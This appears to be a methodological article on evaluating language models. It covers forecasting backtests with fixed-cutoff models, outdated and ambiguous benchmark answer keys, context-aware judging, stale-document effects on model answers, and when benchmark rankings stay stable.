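A model can't have memorized events that happened after the last of its training data was written. For this reason, He, Lv and colleagues built a family of chat models with fixed cutoffs (*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, 2025). According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the related ChronoGPT series has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and another series, TiMaGPT, covers cutoffs from 2011 to 2022.

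These models are much smaller than the leading ones. Qian and colleagues tested several of them on FinDendro and found accuracy between 25% and 30% both before and after the models' cutoffs, about the same as guessing. Testing them in place of GPT-5 therefore reveals little about how well GPT-5 forecasts.

Other projects use much older text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. To keep modern ideas out of its post-training, they allowed only words that appear in the historical documents. A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. For comparison, its developers trained a modern model of the same design with the same amount of computation.

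With a model like talkie, researchers can test forecasts over decades without waiting for the events to happen. *Introducing talkie* measures how surprising short descriptions of historical events are to a 13-billion-parameter model of this kind. Descriptions of events after the model's cutoff were more surprising, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and the effect then levelled off. This test measures how predictable later events are from older text, but it gives little evidence of how well a current model forecasts next year's events.

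### Further problems with forecasting tests

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. Suppose a visitor from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040, and already knows the answer. Paleka and colleagues point out that the answer must be yes, because the visitor couldn't yet know that it was no. Backtests have the same problem if they include every question that already has an answer. A question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could appear in a 2025 backtest only if the answer was no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. Researchers can avoid it by including only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

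Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question suggests the answer is yes.

Tests on future events also have problems. Many questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and a model that finds the current odds can match human forecasters by copying them. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the odds and measuring how much the models improve on them.

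A leaderboard can also rank an overconfident model first. Suppose the answers to all the questions in a test depend on one election that either candidate is equally likely to win. A model that answers 50% every time scores 0.25. A model that answers as if one candidate were certain to win scores 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. Its average of 0.5 is much worse, but it has a 50% chance of coming first. Testing models over several separate periods makes such luck less likely to last.

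### Whether backtests can be corrected

Li and colleagues conclude that backtests on events before a model's cutoff are methodologically flawed and recommend against using them to compare forecasting ability. Zhang and Stadie argue that researchers can keep such backtests if they have one reliable reference, such as a known cutoff or a clean model. Both sets of findings imply that telling a model to ignore later events is not enough to prevent hindsight, but the two papers differ on whether outside information can make up for this.

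So far, the corrections seem good enough to detect heavy contamination but not to rank models with similar scores. If a backtest shows one model ahead of another by 0.03, and leakage could add up to 0.05 to a score unnoticed, the ranking may be wrong. The risk is greatest when the models have different cutoffs, because the newer one's training data includes more of the outcomes.

Testing models on events that have not yet happened avoids leakage from both memory and search, and Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard. Its main drawback is that a test of one-year forecasts takes at least a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The saved forecasts can still serve as clean references for later models, as they did for GPT-5.5.

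A faster option is to use events that happened after the model's cutoff but before the test, and to let the model search stored copies of old web pages. For a model released four months after its cutoff, this gives about four months of events on release day, or less with a safety margin. That may be enough to compare short-term forecasts, but not to test an investment strategy over ten years of booms and recessions.

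For such long periods, researchers can at least estimate a range. He and colleagues describe the accuracy of their fixed-cutoff models as a conservative lower bound on what is predictable without leakage. A leading model's backtest gives a rough upper bound on how well that model would perform without leakage, as long as leakage helps more than it misleads. A trading strategy that loses money even with hindsight probably isn't worth testing further, but a profit that depends on hindsight is no reason to expect future profits.

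## Outdated answers and missing context in evaluations

An outdated answer key can make a model look worse than it is by marking correct answers wrong. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, asks for the world's most populous country and lists China as the answer. India overtook China that year, so a model that now answers "India" gets no credit, while a model with older knowledge gets credit for answering "China".

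### Outdated answer keys

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five benchmarks of factual questions to find out how common outdated answers are. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers, and put the same questions to eight models.

The drift score is the share of time-sensitive questions for which the benchmark's answer differs from the current one. The misleading rate is the share of time-sensitive questions for which a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong because the benchmark's answer differs.

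| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions (% of all) | Drift score (%) | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2 | 37.1 | 9.2–19.9 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8 | 63.8 | 7.6–17.1 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 9.5–24.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6 | 36.9 | 8.1–23.1 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2 | 28.3 | 10.5–22.5 |

The highest and lowest drift scores, 63.8% and 24.2%, are probably copying mistakes. To two decimal places, they equal the accuracy of a tested model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the same two benchmarks. They also conflict with the paper's other results. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but not the benchmark's 24% of the time, and the benchmark's answer but not the current one 11% of the time. The two answers must differ in all these cases, so at least 35% of the benchmark's answers were outdated, more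 than the reported 24.2%. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini matched both answers 61% of the time, so at most 39% were outdated, less than the reported 63.8%.

A peer reviewer of the paper pointed out that most questions in these benchmarks are not time-sensitive. The reviewer multiplied the published figures and found that only 0.8% to 8.8% of all questions had outdated answers. Jiang and colleagues replied that this understates the problem, because models regularly lose marks for correct answers to the time-sensitive questions.

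On TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer 51.3% of the time and the benchmark's outdated answer 35.6% of the time. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 25.0% and 32.5%. Since a fifth of the questions are time-sensitive, scoring against the outdated answers lowers GPT-4o-mini's overall score by about 3 points and raises Llama's by about 1.5. Shifts of this size could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores, but they would not hide a large difference.

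Human reviewers judged about 90% of a sample of 105 answers retrieved by the web search to be accurate. If 30% of a benchmark's answers are outdated and a tenth of the searches return something wrong, up to another 7% of the answers will look outdated although they are still correct. Seven of the eight models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. Today's leading models know more recent facts, so outdated answers probably lower their scores more.

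### Outdated passages and documents

BoolQ supplies a passage with each yes-or-no question, and the passages can be outdated too. Jiang and colleagues took the share of questions on which a model gave the current answer and subtracted the share on which it gave the benchmark's answer. Without passages, the difference was +4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini and +2.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. With passages, it was −14.9 and −12.2. All eight models agreed more with the old answers than with the current ones when given passages, although Llama 2 did so to the same degree without passages.

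It is debatable whether this is an error. BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that answers from the passage is doing what the test requires. The question is at fault because it doesn't specify whether the answer should reflect the passage or the present day.

An outdated document can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where the official answer had changed. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without help, then added one genuine but superseded document. A Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. When also instructed to follow the document over prior knowledge, they switched in 66% and 75% of cases, though they were then partly obeying an instruction. The newer GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of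 its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document per question.

### Questions that never had one answer

The Natural Questions benchmark includes the question "Who is the richest club in the championship?" The question doesn't specify which championship, which year or how to measure wealth. The benchmark's answer is Manchester City, so GPT-4o's answer, Leicester City, counts as wrong.

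In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to detect such underspecified questions. The model flagged 15.9% of a sample from TriviaQA and 53.4% of FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require several facts. These percentages are approximate, because the model classified only 71% to 77% of labelled questions correctly.

The researchers then had models rewrite the flagged questions to add the missing context. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 37.0% to 57.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 38.8% to 50.0%. These gains are an upper bound on the benefit, since the rewriting model saw the correct answers and could add hints. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) describes a rewriting method that tries to keep the answer out and reports an average gain of 13 percentage points across several benchmarks.

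Questions about pictures have the same problem. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) found that 59% of the questions in one benchmark and 47% in another were ambiguous. The most common omission was the place or how specifically to name it. If the question is where an animal lives, "North America" and "the United States" may both be correct, but only one matches the answer key.

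### Judging answers with and without context

A question like "Is coffee good for you?" has no answer key, so testers usually show two models' answers to people or to other language models and ask which is better. The best answer depends on who is asking, which the judges don't know. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing information as follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Language models wrote about nine of these pairs per query for 1,881 queries from five benchmarks.

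The table shows how often judges preferred each of two models, in percent. The rest were ties.

| Who saw the context | Human judges: GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 / 49 | 39 / 53 |
| Judges only | 41 / 51 | 54 / 46 |
| Judges and answering models | 53 / 33 | 68 / 32 |

Context reversed the ranking, but with human judges this happened only when the models had also been given the context to write their answers. The same was true of another pair, Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large. The human reversals therefore came from how well the models used the context, not from better judgement of the same answers. Each human comparison covered fewer than 100 queries, so the nine-point lead in the top row could be due to chance.

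Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of judges who sided with the majority. Context raised agreement by about 3 to 9 percentage points among human judges, from 66–71% to at most 76%, and by about 3 to 11 points among model judges. Three people choosing between two answers at random would average 75% on this measure, or somewhat less if they sometimes declared a tie, so the human judges agreed only weakly even with context. With context, both human and model judges also mentioned surface features, such as style and length, 5 to 7 percentage points less often in their written reasons.

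*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how context about the user changes safety ratings. The researchers had a language model rate health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7. Without information about the user, the advice averaged about 5, or "safe". When the rating model saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a chronic illness, low income and little support, the same advice averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Adding up to five facts about the user to the question improved the advice but didn't close the gap. The researchers did not formally check the model's ratings against human ratings.

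These profiles were invented, but a larger study used real people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, including 15,555 conversations about health. A model judge given only the conversation rated 21% to 26% of these health conversations high-risk, depending on the country. When it was also given what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. The ratings for fitness advice changed most, going from among the safest to among the riskiest once the judge had information about users' medical conditions.

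A judge might become more cautious just from reading a list of illnesses. Low-vulnerability profiles did not lower the ratings in the study by Kempermann and colleagues, so a profile alone doesn't lower them. Rating each answer again with another patient's profile would be a stronger check.

Model judges don't always use the context they get. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on deciding whether user requests were safe. Explanations of slang and events from after July 2024 raised their average F1, a combined measure of missed and false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations of regional terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because the judges had already learned those terms in training. When the instructions defined safety differently from the judges' training, the judges mostly applied the definition they had learned. Malaviya and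 colleagues' method therefore works best where a judge has not learned a firm standard, and a tester who tells a judge to apply local rules should check that its verdicts change.

### Holding out dates and sites

Tests such as Wild-Time and WILDS, which hold out later years or whole hospitals, measure how much accuracy a model loses in a new context but don't identify the cause. A model's accuracy at one held-out hospital also does little to predict its accuracy at another.

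The usual check for leakage compares a language model's scores before and after its knowledge cutoff, but the result can also depend on how testers write the questions. In *Test of Time* (not the benchmark of the same name), Zhang, Dev and colleagues made two sets of questions from the same material. They made one set by removing a word from sentences and had a language model write the other. The two sets gave very different patterns of accuracy over time, so a fall in accuracy after the cutoff, or the lack of one, may come from the style of question.

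### Changing only the context

A paired test changes only one feature of the situation, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from that feature. Ahmed and colleagues ran such tests on 50 of their cases. They kept the document, the question and the two possible answers the same, but gave a date in the prompt that was either before or after the official advice changed.

Changing the date alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. The large models could therefore apply an explicit time limit. The failure with dates alone is harder to interpret, because a model that had never learned of the change couldn't tell from a date that the document was outdated.

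Paired tests show what causes a failure but not how often it affects users. A model might fail every pair about a rule that changed last year even if few users ask about such rules. Tests that vary the date, like those that vary the location, need pairs in which the answer should stay the same.

### Dating and refreshing the answers

The simplest way to fix an outdated answer key is to store the period for which each answer is correct, such as "China until 2023, India since then" for the world's most populous country. Testers can then score the same question for any reference date. Scoring a model against the answer at its knowledge cutoff measures whether it learned what it could have learned, while scoring it against today's answer measures whether its answer is useful now. Storing periods doesn't help when the answer has no clear date of change, as with medical advice that shifts gradually.

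An answer that is correct now still needs checking later. Jiang and colleagues paid $49.53 to look up current answers to 798 questions, about six cents each. Roughly a tenth of the results contained errors, and having people find them would cost more than the lookups did. Some benchmarks cannot be repaired cheaply, and *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes criteria for retiring them, including high error rates and assumptions that no longer hold.

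Changing a test makes old and new scores hard to compare. If a model scores 80% on last year's version and 76% on this year's, the model may be outdated, or the new questions may be harder. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, treats scores as comparable only within one version and keeps old results but labels them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether models can identify a word's meaning in a sentence, records the exact model version and the evaluation date with every result. Testers can also run a few older models on the new version. If their scores fall by four points too, the questions have probably become harder.

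### Averages that hide a failing group

Suppose a company tests two assistants on 1,000 questions about employment law, 900 from users in the United States and 100 from users in Ireland:

| | US questions correct | Irish questions correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 855 of 900 (95%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 89.5% |
| Assistant B | 792 of 900 (88%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | 87.7% |

Assistant A has the higher overall score, but it gives most Irish users a wrong answer, perhaps because it applies American law to them. If the share of Irish questions rises above about 13%, assistant B has the higher overall score, although neither assistant has changed.

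Reporting scores by context reveals this, but only for groups the tester recorded. Small groups also produce misleading results. If an assistant is right 80% of the time in each of 50 countries and the test has 20 questions per country, chance alone will usually give at least one country a score of 60% or less. The tester should collect new questions from that country before concluding that the assistant fails there.

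### When rankings stay stable

Some evidence suggests that rankings are more robust than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight benchmarks on which agents carry out tasks such as programming. To save money, Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, then checked whether this shorter test ranked new agents in the same order as the full one. On one benchmark, the number of agents doubled to 101 in three and a half months, and many of the new ones used new software around the model. As new agents arrived, the rank correlation between the short and full tests was 0.921 (0.90 in the paper's main table), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Predictions of the agents' scores were much less reliable.

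New conditions that affect every agent in the same way can make an evaluation's scores wrong without changing the ranking. For example, all scores might drop by ten points, or all the gaps between agents might halve.

The 0.921 figure compares a short test with a full one, not rankings from two dates, and the correct results for the tasks did not change in between. It therefore doesn't show that rankings stay the same when the answer key is outdated. Outdated answers and a change of country both affect models unequally, as the results for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B showed for the first and those for the two assistants showed for the second, so either can reverse the order in which models rank.

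Ndzomga also expects the method to fail after a large jump in ability. If new agents solve nearly all the tasks that used to separate good agents from weak ones, the short test can no longer rank them. Operators should therefore run the full benchmark from time to time and choose new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75.

Even when the correlation is high, a test of many agents can separate the strong from the weak but put the top agents in the wrong order if their scores are similar. According to *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, when the best systems are within a point of each other, the few percent of labels that are wrong start to determine their ranking.
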